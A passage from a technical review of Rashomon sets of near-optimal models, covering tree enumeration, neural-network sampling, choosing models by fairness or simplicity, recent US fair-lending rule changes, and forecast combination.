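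Xin and colleagues report running times and the number of trees found per second, and multiplying the two gives the totals below. They set λ to 0.01 and ε to 0.10 for these data sets, except that ε was 0.15 for the voting records.

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no predictors | Running time | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 (artificial benchmark) | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million |
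| COMPAS (rearrest within two years) | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 |
| Bar coupons | 1,913 | 15 | 4.4 minutes | 5.1 million |
| FICO (loan default) | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 |
| Congressional voting records | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 |

The counts are very sensitive to the settings. Halving λ on COMPAS and raising the tolerance to 15% increased the set from 265,000 trees to about 10¹².

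Many of these trees may be near-duplicates, but not all are. On Monk2, Xin and colleagues kept only the best tree for each combination of predictors and mapped those that remained. These trees often began with different questions, and the ten best were scattered across the map.

The full list also shows how little of the set other methods find. Random forests, which grow many trees on resampled data, produced about 210 members of the COMPAS set in the three seconds that TreeFARMS took to find all 265,000. Running GOSDT on random subsamples did worse, because it mostly returned the same best tree or trees that fell outside the set when scored on the full data.

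### Newer enumeration methods

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance, ε, in advance and returns its trees in no particular order. A user who sets ε too high may have to wait for billions of trees, and a run that stops early may have missed the best ones. SORTD, the program by Arslan and colleagues, produces trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the best 1,000.

SORTD keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each branch. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right have 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The next candidates replace one side with its second-best subtree, which gives 0.42 for the right side or 0.50 for the left. SORTD returns the tree with 0.42 next, keeps the other in a queue, and computes further subtrees only when it needs them.

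In tests on 30 data sets, SORTD found complete sets up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. It can also enumerate regression trees, which predict quantities. It still needs yes-or-no predictors and cannot handle deep trees.

Arslan and colleagues also checked how many trees one needs to learn which predictors matter. They compared the five most important predictors according to the best 100 trees with those according to the best 10,000. These largely agreed on 26 of 29 data sets, compared with 19 when they used the single best tree instead of the best 100. The complete rankings of predictors were less stable and agreed well on 17 data sets. So the number of trees needed can depend on what one wants to know about the set.

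*Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees* notes that exact enumeration of sparse trees still takes immense memory and running time, so several recent programs trade completeness for speed. RESPLIT, from *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), combines an exact search with quick rules for choosing splits. Most of the trees it returns belong to the true set, and nearly all the others come within 0.01 of the threshold. These results don't show what share of the good trees it finds, but the importance it assigns to each predictor was almost the same as with the full set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports that its approximation recovers the set far better than running a fast tree-building program on repeated resamples of the data.

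For models other than decision trees, Arslan and colleagues list methods that cover rule sets, risk scores and additive models, which add up a separate function of each predictor. For sparse additive models, Chen and co-authors approximate the Rashomon set with ellipsoids, similar to the ellipsoid that describes the set exactly for least squares. Xin and colleagues note that Hara and co-authors' older method for rule lists returns only one model for each collection of conditions, so its output is a small part of the Rashomon set.

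### Sampling near-optimal neural networks

With neural networks, researchers have to settle for collecting some of the near-optimal models, which they do in one of three ways.

The most common way to find neural networks in the Rashomon set is retraining. Researchers train the network many times, with new random starting weights, a new order of the data or a resampled data set, and keep the networks whose loss is within the tolerance. Each attempt requires a full training run.

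Adversarial weight perturbation starts from one trained network and searches for conflicting predictions. It adjusts the weights to push the prediction for a given case toward another answer, as far as the tolerance allows, then repeats this for other answers and cases.

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes a method that needs much less computation. Without further training, it multiplies the weights of a trained network by random factors and checks whether the loss is still within the tolerance. The factors are either normally distributed around 1 or restricted to 0 and 1, where a 0 removes the weight.

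These methods can reach very different parts of the same set. In the regression with two highly correlated predictors, for example, the near-optimal weights at a tolerance of 0.01 form an ellipse around the best pair, 0.5 and 0.5. The ellipse extends 1.0 from that pair in one direction and only 0.07 in the other.

Retraining with new starting weights would find only one model here, because every successful run ends at the loss's single lowest point. Retraining on resampled data would find more models, because the estimates vary most in the direction that the data constrain least. A search for extreme predictions would reach the edge of the ellipse.

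Multiplying the weights by random factors would mostly produce models near the centre. If the factors have a standard deviation of 0.1, each weight typically moves by 0.05, and most of the resulting models stay in the set. But the models that put all the weight on one predictor are 0.71 from the centre, or about 14 standard deviations of a weight's movement, so random draws would practically never find them. Factors with a larger spread would push most draws out of the set in the narrow direction. Setting one of the two weights to zero doesn't help either, because it raises the loss by 0.25, or 25 times the tolerance.

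Unlike this regression, neural networks have many separate regions of low loss, so retraining with new starting weights can find quite different models. The dropout experiments compared all three methods on six small data sets from finance and medicine, using a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table shows how many times faster dropout with normally distributed factors produced a network than each alternative, on the four data sets with both comparisons. The times exclude training the first network.

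| Data set | Faster than retraining | Faster than weight perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 268 times | 5,345 times |
| Dermatology | 29 times | 1,122 times |
| Mammography | 130 times | 4,238 times |
| Contraception | 78 times | 2,953 times |

Weight perturbation was 20 to 39 times slower per network than retraining, but it found the most conflicting predictions for a given tolerance. Dropout came second on most measures. Retraining found almost no ambiguity on the mammography data and a bank marketing data set.

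*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* acknowledges that, for larger networks, dropout may explore only models close to the original network and do worse than retraining. It suggests retraining a few networks first and applying dropout to each. This seems sensible, because retraining can reach separate regions of low loss and dropout can explore around each of them with little computation.

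### Why samples understate the extremes

Missing a single model can lower a set's measured ambiguity. Suppose 1% of the near-optimal models would approve an applicant whom the reference model rejects. A random sample of 100 models misses all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If only 0.1% would approve the applicant, the sample misses them all 90% of the time. If this 0.1% figure held for every applicant, the true ambiguity would be 100%, but a sample of 100 models would on average show less than 10%.

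This calculation assumes that every near-optimal model is equally likely to be drawn. Xin and colleagues can sample this way from the trees that TreeFARMS has stored, and they used such samples to estimate the lowest and highest importance of each predictor. A quarter of the trees was usually enough. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee equal chances, and a given training procedure may be practically unable to reach some near-optimal networks, however often it is repeated.

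The same reasoning applies to discrepancy and to the range of predictions for one person, since both are maxima over the set. The dropout paper describes any estimate from a sample as an underestimate of predictive multiplicity. That is too broad, because some of its measures are averages. If most near-optimal models agree and a sample consists mainly of the few that don't, the average disagreement in the sample will be too high. Weight perturbation searches for models that disagree, so its results are informative about extremes but can be misleading about typical disagreement.

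A sampled set can also contain models that don't belong to the full set, because the best network researchers trained may be worse than the best in the class.

### Changing one source of randomness at a time

Apicella and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of training one randomises: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout. Dropout switches off random units at each training step to reduce overfitting. It differs from the sampling method above, which alters a network after training.

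They trained pools of 100 networks each, of four types. In three types they varied one source of randomness and fixed the other two, and in the fourth they varied all three. They repeated this with four batch sizes (the number of cases the network processes before each update of its weights) and five data sets, for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 networks. Three of the data sets were tables of measurements for recognising spoken letters, handwritten digits and types of waveform, and for these they used a network with two hidden layers. For the other two, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small images of objects and clothing respectively, they used ResNet-20, a deeper image network. They applied ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points.

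These are the average test accuracies with a batch size of 32, followed by the standard deviation across the 100 networks:

| Data set | Starting weights vary | Data order varies | Dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken letters | 86.2% ± 1.6 | 86.4% ± 1.2 | 86.3% ± 0.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% ± 0.6 | 95.8% ± 0.3 | 95.8% ± 0.3 |
| Waveforms | 84.5% ± 1.3 | 83.2% ± 1.2 | 83.2% ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% ± 0.3 | 86.6% ± 0.3 | 86.8% ± 0.3 |
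| Fashion-MNIST | 93.0% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 0.2 | 92.9% ± 0.2 |

On the three tabular data sets, accuracy varied most among networks trained from different starting weights. Fewer of these networks came close to the best in their pool, so they usually formed the smallest empirical Rashomon sets. Changing the order of the data usually gave the largest sets, and dropout the second largest.

The small sets from different starting weights mostly had the highest ambiguity, while models in the larger sets from the other two sources agreed more. The larger sets had fewer conflicts despite having more chances to contain one, which strengthens this evidence. When all three sources varied, the results were close to those for starting weights alone.

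On the image data sets too, a larger set did not necessarily mean more disagreement. On Fashion-MNIST, nearly the whole pool qualified even at small tolerances, but ambiguity was typically below 20%. On CIFAR-10, the sets grew more gradually, and ambiguity reached about 50%. Part of that difference probably comes from accuracy, since the CIFAR-10 networks made about twice as many errors and so could disagree on more images. Ambiguity on CIFAR-10 levelled off at moderate tolerances, so further networks added few new conflicts.

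The size of a set depends on how many models have similar total errors, while disagreement among their predictions depends on whether they make those errors on the same cases. A hundred near-copies of one network therefore form a large set with almost no ambiguity, but even two equally accurate networks form an ambiguous set if they err on different cases.

Apicella and colleagues also used four explanation methods to find which inputs mattered most to each network, then measured how much these inputs overlapped between pairs of networks that gave the same answer. Overlap was generally lowest between networks with different starting weights, though the source of the difference between networks mattered less for images.

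Resampling was used to check whether 100 networks were enough to estimate what share of a pool is near-optimal. The typical standard deviation of that share was 9.7 percentage points with ten networks and 3.2 with 100. This supports the comparison of set sizes, but it does not show that 100 networks are enough to find all the conflicting predictions.

The experiment also cannot show whether the data or the network caused the differences between the tables and the images, because the two went to different kinds of network. And whenever the starting weights stayed fixed, they came from the same random seed, so the low ambiguity from reordering the data or changing the dropout was measured from only one starting point. Another might have given a different figure.

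The results still suggest caution about studies that randomise only a small part of training. Lockfisch and colleagues, for instance, varied only the starting weights of the last layer in their medical-image networks, so they may have found fewer conflicting diagnoses than if they had varied those of every layer.

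## The case for choosing one model by a further criterion

The first of the four proposals treats a large Rashomon set as an opportunity to choose a model by a criterion other than accuracy. Because the models in the set predict about equally well, the user loses little accuracy by doing so. Semenova and colleagues suggest looking for models that people can read, that treat groups fairly, that rely on trusted variables, or in which, for example, a higher income never lowers a credit score.

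Someone has to choose a model in any case. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices that developers make knowing their effect, choices they make by convention, and arbitrary ones such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. Always deploying the model with the lowest loss doesn't avoid the choice, because when models nearly tie, which one has the lowest loss may depend on the seed.

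### Simplicity

Finding the best small decision tree or short scoring rule is a hard search problem, whereas training a random forest is easy. Many analysts never attempt the search because they don't know whether an accurate tree or rule of that size exists. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, the published version of their 2019 study, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) look for signs that the search will succeed before starting it.

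Their argument uses the Rashomon ratio r, the share of a complex model class that is near-optimal. Suppose the class contains M simple models, spread through it as if drawn at random. Each has probability 1 − r of falling outside the Rashomon set, so the chance that they all do is about (1 − r)ᴹ. With 100,000 simple models and r = 0.0053%, or about one model in 19,000, we would expect 5.3 of the simple models to be near-optimal. The chance of there being none is about 0.5%, so a near-optimal simple model almost certainly exists.

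The analyst still has to find a good simple model from data. Let L∗ be the loss of the best complex model in the whole population, and suppose that some simple model g has a population loss of at most L∗ + ε. Nobody knows which model g is. The analyst just picks the simple model with the lowest loss on the n training cases, and that model does at least as well on those cases as g does. Its training loss therefore can't be much higher than L∗ + ε. It is also unlikely to be far below L∗, because no simple model truly beats the best complex one, and with only M candidates a very lucky score is improbable. For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

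L∗ − √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) ≤ training loss of the best simple model ≤ L∗ + ε + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 100,000 simple models, 10,000 cases, a tolerance of one point and δ = 1%, the training loss lies between 2.9 points below L∗ and 2.5 points above it. The formula does not include the size of the complex class, so the analyst can work with the simple class alone.

The weak point is the assumption that g exists, which nobody can check directly because it concerns the population. Semenova and colleagues also admit that the random spread of simple models is artificial. They prove another theorem without it, under two conditions. The loss must change smoothly, so that models at distance d differ in loss by at most K·d for some constant K, and every near-optimal complex model must have a simple model within distance d. Decision trees with enough leaves can approximate smooth functions this way.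 If the set contains B complex models that are all more than 2d apart, their simple neighbours must all be different, so at least B simple models are about as good.

The existence of an accurate simple model depends mostly on the second condition. If every near-optimal model has a close simple neighbour, then so does the best model, and an accurate simple model exists even when the Rashomon set is tiny. A larger set only adds more such models.

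The benchmark study is better evidence of what happens in practice. Semenova and colleagues ran five standard algorithms on 38 data sets. Logistic regression and single decision trees represented simple models. The others were random forests, boosted trees (which add up the predictions of many small trees) and support vector machines (which can fit curved boundaries between classes). Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five algorithms' training accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other, and each algorithm's test accuracy was within about five points of its training accuracy.

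But "large" here means about 10⁻³⁷ per cent, while the calculation above needed 0.0053%. The random-spread theorem therefore can't explain the results. The ratios are this small mainly because most trees in the class give senseless answers. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and there are 2¹²⁸ ways to write yes or no in them. One labelling out of 2¹²⁸ is 2.9387 × 10⁻³⁷ per cent. Since every sampled tree had the labels that fit the training data, this is the highest ratio the estimate can reach. Dividing a reported ratio by this ceiling gives the share of sampled trees that were near-optimal:

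| Data set | Reported ratio (%) | Share of sampled trees within five points | The five algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 100% | similar |
| Voting | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁷ | 75% | similar |
| HTRU_2 (pulsar signals) | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁷ | 59% | similar |
| Mammography | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁷ | 47% | similar |
| Banknotes | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.03% | all accurate |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | under 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² | less than 1 in 250,000 | all accurate |
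| Monks-2 | under 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² | less than 1 in 250,000 | differ or generalise poorly |
| Eye state | under 1.2 × 10⁻⁴² | less than 1 in 250,000 | differ or generalise poorly |

On the credit card data, then, it hardly mattered which splits a tree used, as long as its leaves had sensible labels. This makes it more plausible that a simple model would do well, although a tree with 128 leaves is not simple. The result also depends on a generous tolerance. If 78% of cardholders repay and the best model is right 82% of the time, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is within five percentage points of the best.

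The banknote and handwriting data show that a small ratio doesn't rule out an accurate simple model. Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard algorithms first. If they all perform about equally well on new data, searching for a simpler model is probably worthwhile. For small trees with yes-or-no predictors, programs such as TreeFARMS now reduce the need for this indirect argument.

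Rudin and co-authors (2024) give an example from credit scoring, in which different types of model score about equally well but rely on different variables. A lender can choose among such models by criteria other than length. It might prefer a model that relies on payment records, which it can verify, to one that relies on self-reported income. It might also avoid a variable that predicts well only because it is currently correlated with another.

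### Fairness

In the United States, the disparate-impact doctrine has given lenders and employers a reason to look for fairer models, because a practice can be unlawful for its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a case proceeds. A plaintiff shows, for example, that a bank approves loans for more men than women. The bank answers that its model is a business necessity, often arguing that no other model is as accurate. The plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same business need.

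A Rashomon set undermines the bank's answer if it contains equally accurate models with a smaller approval gap, because the larger gap is then not necessary for accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) discussed this opportunity to reduce the gap alongside the dangers of multiplicity. Black and co-authors later argued that companies should have to search for such models before a plaintiff does.

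Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) treat the search for a less discriminatory model as an optimisation problem over linear classifiers. The user sets business constraints, such as a minimum accuracy. According to *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), the method either returns the least discriminatory classifier that meets them or shows that none does. The negative result is valuable because a lender that trains fifty models without finding a fairer one has not shown that none exists. However, the result covers only linear classifiers, so a decision tree might still do better.

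Dai and colleagues measured how much a deliberate search gains over a random pick. They describe a model only by its yes-or-no answers for N people, so there are 2ᴺ possible models. If pᵢ is the probability that person i repays a loan, the most accurate model approves everyone with pᵢ above 0.5. Changing its answer for person i lowers the expected number of correct answers by |2pᵢ − 1|, which is close to zero when pᵢ is near 0.5. A model is in the Rashomon set if its changes together lower the expected share of correct answers by at most ε.

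For example, suppose the most accurate model approves six of ten applicants in group A and four of ten in group B. One approved applicant in group A has a repayment probability of 0.52, and one rejected applicant in group B has a probability of 0.47. Rejecting the first reduces the expected number of correct predictions by 0.04, and approving the second reduces it by 0.06. Both groups then have the same approval rate, five in ten. Together, the two changes lower the expected number of correct predictions by 0.10 out of 20, or half a percentage point of accuracy.

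To find the fairest model in the set, Dai and colleagues start with the changes that narrow the gap while using the least tolerance, and continue until the gap closes or no tolerance is left. To draw a typical model instead, they go through the people repeatedly and toss a coin for each one to decide whether to change the model's answer, skipping any change that would push the model out of the set. They compared the two approaches on German Credit (1,000 people), Adult (46,443) and Heritage Health (184,308).

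Removing the gap in positive predictions between groups required a tolerance of less than half a point on German Credit and Heritage Health, and slightly more than two points on Adult. Random models had much larger gaps than the fairest model at the same tolerance. On German Credit with a two-point tolerance, the fairest 2.5% of random models had a gap at least 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. The fairest of 40 random models would reach that level about 64% of the time. On Heritage Health, drawing from all possible models barely reduced the gap, but drawing only logistic regressions worked better.

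Choosing a model at random also lowers accuracy. Dai and colleagues prove that, for large data sets and small tolerances, the average model in their set is less accurate than the best one by nearly the full tolerance, ε. A company that chose at random would therefore lose almost that much accuracy and gain little fairness.

These results are roughly the most a search could achieve, because a real lender has fewer options. The 2ᴺ models include some that treat two people with identical applications differently. The optimised model also uses group membership directly. In the example, it rejects someone from group A whose repayment probability is 0.52 and approves someone from group B with 0.47, so it effectively sets a separate cut-off for each group. Legal scholars disagree about how far the law permits this. A single fixed model also can't share out a scarce good by lottery, because it gives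 the same applicant the same answer every time.

### US law in late 2026

Federal pressure to search for less discriminatory models has weakened considerably. In lending, the main rule was Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) uses to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It used to include an "effects test", which made a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group unlawful unless the practice met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory alternative could not reasonably meet. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) cites a 2023 report that the CFPB had warned lenders to search for such alternatives.

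In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21. The rule states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether the courts will agree with the CFPB's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

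The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The housing department proposed in January to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. But Kelly (2026) notes in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* that court precedent still recognises disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

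Some states are moving the other way. In the State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, 14 attorneys general maintain that state and federal protections against disparate impact remain enforceable. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices, the same difficulty that separate cut-offs raise (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

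A lender's duty to look for a fairer model therefore depends on the type of loan, the state and the outcome of pending lawsuits. In practice, regulators' examinations may matter more than the wording of the rules. Black and Bogen (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending and found that these examinations had been the main reason for compliance work. Even then, companies varied widely in how they searched for alternatives. Now that the CFPB no longer uses disparate impact in its supervision, fewer lenders will probably search.

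### Usefulness for the decision

People act on forecasts, so another criterion is the cost of acting on each model's forecasts. Suppose a shop stocks exactly the number of units that a model forecasts, and loses 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet and 1 for each unsold unit. One model forecasts 90 units, another forecasts 110, and demand turns out to be 100. Both forecasts are off by 10, so absolute error and squared error rate them equally. But following the first costs the shop 10 × 4 = 40, and following the second costs it 10 × 1 = 10.

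One could object that the models tied only because the loss did not measure the real cost. The second model wins when both are scored by cost, so no further criterion is needed. This is right for a shop that knows its costs, which should use them to train and compare its models. The best stock level is higher than the middle of the likely range of demand. One more unit saves 4 if demand exceeds the current stock and costs 1 otherwise, so the shop should keep adding units until the chance of running out falls to 20%.

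Better losses don't get rid of ties, though. A forecast of 97.5 would leave 2.5 units of demand unmet and also cost 10, so it ties with the forecast of 110. The shop may still care whether it turns customers away or throws goods out, for reasons its cost figures don't include. A forecast may also have many users with different costs. For a shop with the opposite costs, 1 for a missing unit and 4 for a surplus one, the forecast of 90 is better than the forecast of 110. A public forecasting office can't train one model on everybody's costs, but it could publish several near-equal models and let users choose.

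They have to choose before they know the demand, so they need a record of past errors. Suppose model A was ten units too low on 80% of past days and ten too high on the rest, while model B was ten too high on 80% and ten too low on the rest. Their average errors are equal. With the original costs, the daily averages are:

| Model | Cost if the shop follows the forecasts | Lowest cost after adding or subtracting a constant |
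|---|---|---|
| A, usually too low | 34 | 4 |
| B, usually too high | 16 | 16 |

Without any correction, B's forecasts are much cheaper to follow. But if the shop adds ten units to every forecast from A, it has exactly the right stock on 80% of days and 20 surplus units on the others, for an average cost of 4. No constant correction brings B's cost below 16. The shop should therefore compare what each model costs when it uses that model as well as it can, because comparing uncorrected costs would lead it to choose B wrongly.

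### Overfitting the further criterion

A more general objection is that the model that scores best on some criterion, out of many, may do so by luck. Ganesh and colleagues warn that choosing among many trained models risks overfitting. Dai and colleagues report that *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer et al., 2024) found the same problem with fairer models, which may not stay fairer on new people.

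The effect can be large. Suppose a lender has 1,000 near-optimal models, all with a true approval gap of ten points, and tests them on the same 500 applicants from each group. If any two models disagree on a tenth of the applicants in each group, in random directions, the measured gaps will vary by chance around their average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The smallest of the 1,000 measured gaps is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. The model with that measurement will seem to have a gap of about 5.4 points, but its gap on new applicants will be ten.

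The standard remedy is to choose the model on one sample and measure its gap on another. The second measurement is unbiased because the lender makes it for only one model, though with 500 applicants per group it still has a standard error of about three points. Dai and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Adult data, using separate parts to estimate the repayment-style probabilities, set the cut-offs for each group and measure the remaining gap. They present the results as evidence that their fairer models generalise. They also compute accuracy from estimated probabilities instead of observed outcomes, so a model doesn't score higher for matching outcomes that occurred by chance.

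Trying fewer models also helps. A developer can add a fairness penalty to training to steer toward a fairer model, instead of training a thousand models and keeping the one that scores as fairest, which may have done so by chance. Training with the penalty can also overfit, so the model still needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

The objection applies differently to simplicity, because a tree with five leaves has five leaves on any sample. Its accuracy can still be a fluke, but this risk grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates (see the formula for simple models above), so choosing from a small class of simple models limits it. Fairness and cost are harder to guarantee because we can only estimate them from data.

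### Choosing a convenient answer

Anyone free to choose among near-optimal models can pick a convenient one instead of a good one. In the earlier regression with two highly correlated predictors, an analyst could pick one that gives the second predictor whichever sign suits their argument. A lender could choose the model with the smallest approval gap and not mention that it wrongly rejects more creditworthy women than another equally accurate model does. Both could truthfully say that no other model was much more accurate.

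Defenders of choice can reply that this freedom exists whether or not anyone talks about Rashomon sets. An analyst who reports one model may have tried fifty. Studying the whole set at least shows how much freedom the analyst had. Semenova and colleagues point out that one can use it to check how far a result depends on the analyst's choices. In the regression, this check would show that the claim about the sign is worthless, but that the sum of the two weights hardly varies across the set.

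Cheating is also harder if the chooser commits to the criterion and the tolerance before seeing the candidates, and reports the results on other plausible criteria as well. Outsiders can then check the choice. With a method like that of Gillis and co-authors, an auditor can look for a fairer classifier that meets the lender's own constraints, and if there is one, the lender has to explain why it didn't use it. But this works only if the auditor has access to the data and somebody has a reason to do the audit. In US lending, regulators' examinations used to provide much of that reason.

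## The case for combining the models

Choosing one model from a Rashomon set means discarding the others. Forecasters have traditionally preferred to keep several models and average their predictions.

### Why averaging works

Suppose m models forecast f₁, …, fₘ. Their average is f̄, and the outcome is y. Each model's error has two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Now square both sides and average over the models. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of fᵢ − f̄. That average is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains can be rearranged as

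(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose two models forecast 40 and 60 hospital admissions, and 48 patients arrive. The squared errors are 64 and 144, which average 104. Each forecast is 10 away from the average forecast of 50, so the spread is 100. The average forecast is off by 2, so its squared error is 4, which equals 104 − 100.

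The average forecast's squared error is never higher than the mean of its members' squared errors, but it can be higher than the best member's. If 38 patients had arrived, the two forecasts' squared errors would have been 4 and 484, with a mean of 244, and the average forecast's would have been 144.

With near-equal models, this risk is small. Every model in a Rashomon set has a loss of at most L∗ + ε, so their average loss is also at most L∗ + ε. If D is the spread averaged over all cases, the combined forecast has a loss of at most L∗ + ε − D, and it beats the best member whenever D is greater than ε. The best candidates for combining are therefore models that are about equally accurate but disagree a lot. Adding a much worse model can make the forecast worse. If two models have uncorrelated errors that average zero, and each has a mean squared error of 100, their average has a mean squared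 error of 50. If the second model has a mean squared error of 400 instead, the average has one of 125, which is worse than the first model alone.

In some model classes, D can never exceed ε on the training data. For example, an average of linear regressions is a linear regression, so it can't have a lower training loss than the best one. But an average of eight-leaf trees is usually not an eight-leaf tree, so it can have a lower training loss than any of them.

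Yes-or-no votes have no such guarantee. In the earlier example of models A, B and C, a majority vote is wrong only on case 1, so it makes one mistake while each model makes two. But if A and B were both wrong on case 1, B and C on case 2, and A and C on case 3, each model would still make two mistakes and the vote would make three.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Combining models with equal weights often predicts as well as or better than using weights estimated from past performance, even though estimation can give more weight to the more accurate models. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. It is puzzling because estimation can also produce equal weights. The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than better weights would improve it.

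Suppose two forecasts have errors that average zero, with variances of 100 and 120 and a covariance of 60. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the mean squared error of the combination is

100w² + 120(1 − w)² + 120w(1 − w) = 84 + 100(w − 0.6)²

The best weight is 0.6, with an error of 84, while equal weights give 85. Estimating w from n past forecasts is a regression on the gap between the two forecasts. The estimate has a variance of about 84/(100n), which adds 84/n to the error on average. After 21 weeks, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.2 and the expected error is 88, which is worse than equal weights. Estimated weights have a lower expected error than equal weights only after more than 84 weeks, or about three flu seasons. With more models there are more weights to estimate, and the best weights may change while the data are being collected.

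Weekly flu forecasts in the United States provide a good test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a project called FluSight, in which about 30 academic and industry teams forecast hospital admissions. The CDC combines their forecasts by taking the median, without weights. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared this with ensembles that gave more weight to teams with better scores over the previous two, four or six weeks. They used the weighted interval score, which adds up the widths of a forecast's prediction intervals and penalties for outcomes that fall outside them, so lower is better. These are the national scores divided by the unweighted median's, so numbers below 1 are improvements:

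| Weighted ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each season, at least one weighting beat the plain median, but no weighting did so in all three. The four-week median tied for best in the first season and was the worst of the six in the second. The weighted means did terribly in 2022–23, probably because one extreme forecast can pull a mean far off while hardly moving a median.

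Weighting did better for individual states, where both two-week versions beat the plain median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues still suggest that the plain median may be preferable until a weighting method beats it more consistently.

The CDC had adopted performance-based weights once before, for the 2018–19 season. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.* describes how a group of forecasters assembled 21 systems and evaluated the weighted ensemble over seven past seasons. Frutos and colleagues couldn't learn from earlier seasons because the submitted models changed from year to year. If estimation error explains the puzzle, weights should work better with the seven-season record.

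One could also drop the weaker models and weight the rest equally. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues tried this in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026), using a year of COVID-19 forecasts for five European countries. Each week they kept the three, five, eight or ten models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. This did not consistently improve on the median of all available models. Adding models did help, mostly when going from two to four.

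They also found no clear relation between how much an ensemble's members differed and how well it performed. This may look like a contradiction of the error identity, but the identity says that disagreement helps only if the average error stays the same. A set of forecasts can also be more spread out because some of them are bad. (The identity also applies to means and squared error, whereas these ensembles used medians and the interval score.)

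### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

There are two well-known ways to derive weights from the data, and they can give very different results for near-equal models.

Bayesian model averaging treats each model's weight as the probability that the model is the true one. It multiplies the model's prior probability by the probability the model gave to the observed outcomes, then rescales the results to add up to 1. (If a model has unknown parameters, the method first averages over them.) If one model's average log loss is ε worse than another's, its likelihood after n cases is exp(−nε) times the other's (see the section on tolerances). With ε = 0.01 and equal priors, the better model gets 73% of the weight after 100 cases and 99.995% after 1,000. In the long run, the method usually gives nearly all the weight to a single model.

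Bayesian model averaging eventually puts almost all the weight on one model, which makes sense if one of the models is true. If none is, a mixture may predict better than any single model. Stacking instead chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the lowest loss, using predictions for cases that the models were not trained on.

Suppose two models forecast rain, and there are two equally common kinds of day that nobody can tell apart in advance. On the first kind, model A gives a probability of 0.80 to what actually happens, and model B gives 0.39. On the second kind, A gives 0.40 and B gives 0.80. The average log losses are:

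| Forecast | Weight on A | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 0.570 |
| B alone | 0% | 0.582 |
| Bayesian model averaging after 1,000 days | over 99.999% | 0.570 |
| Stacking, with ample data | 52% | 0.515 |

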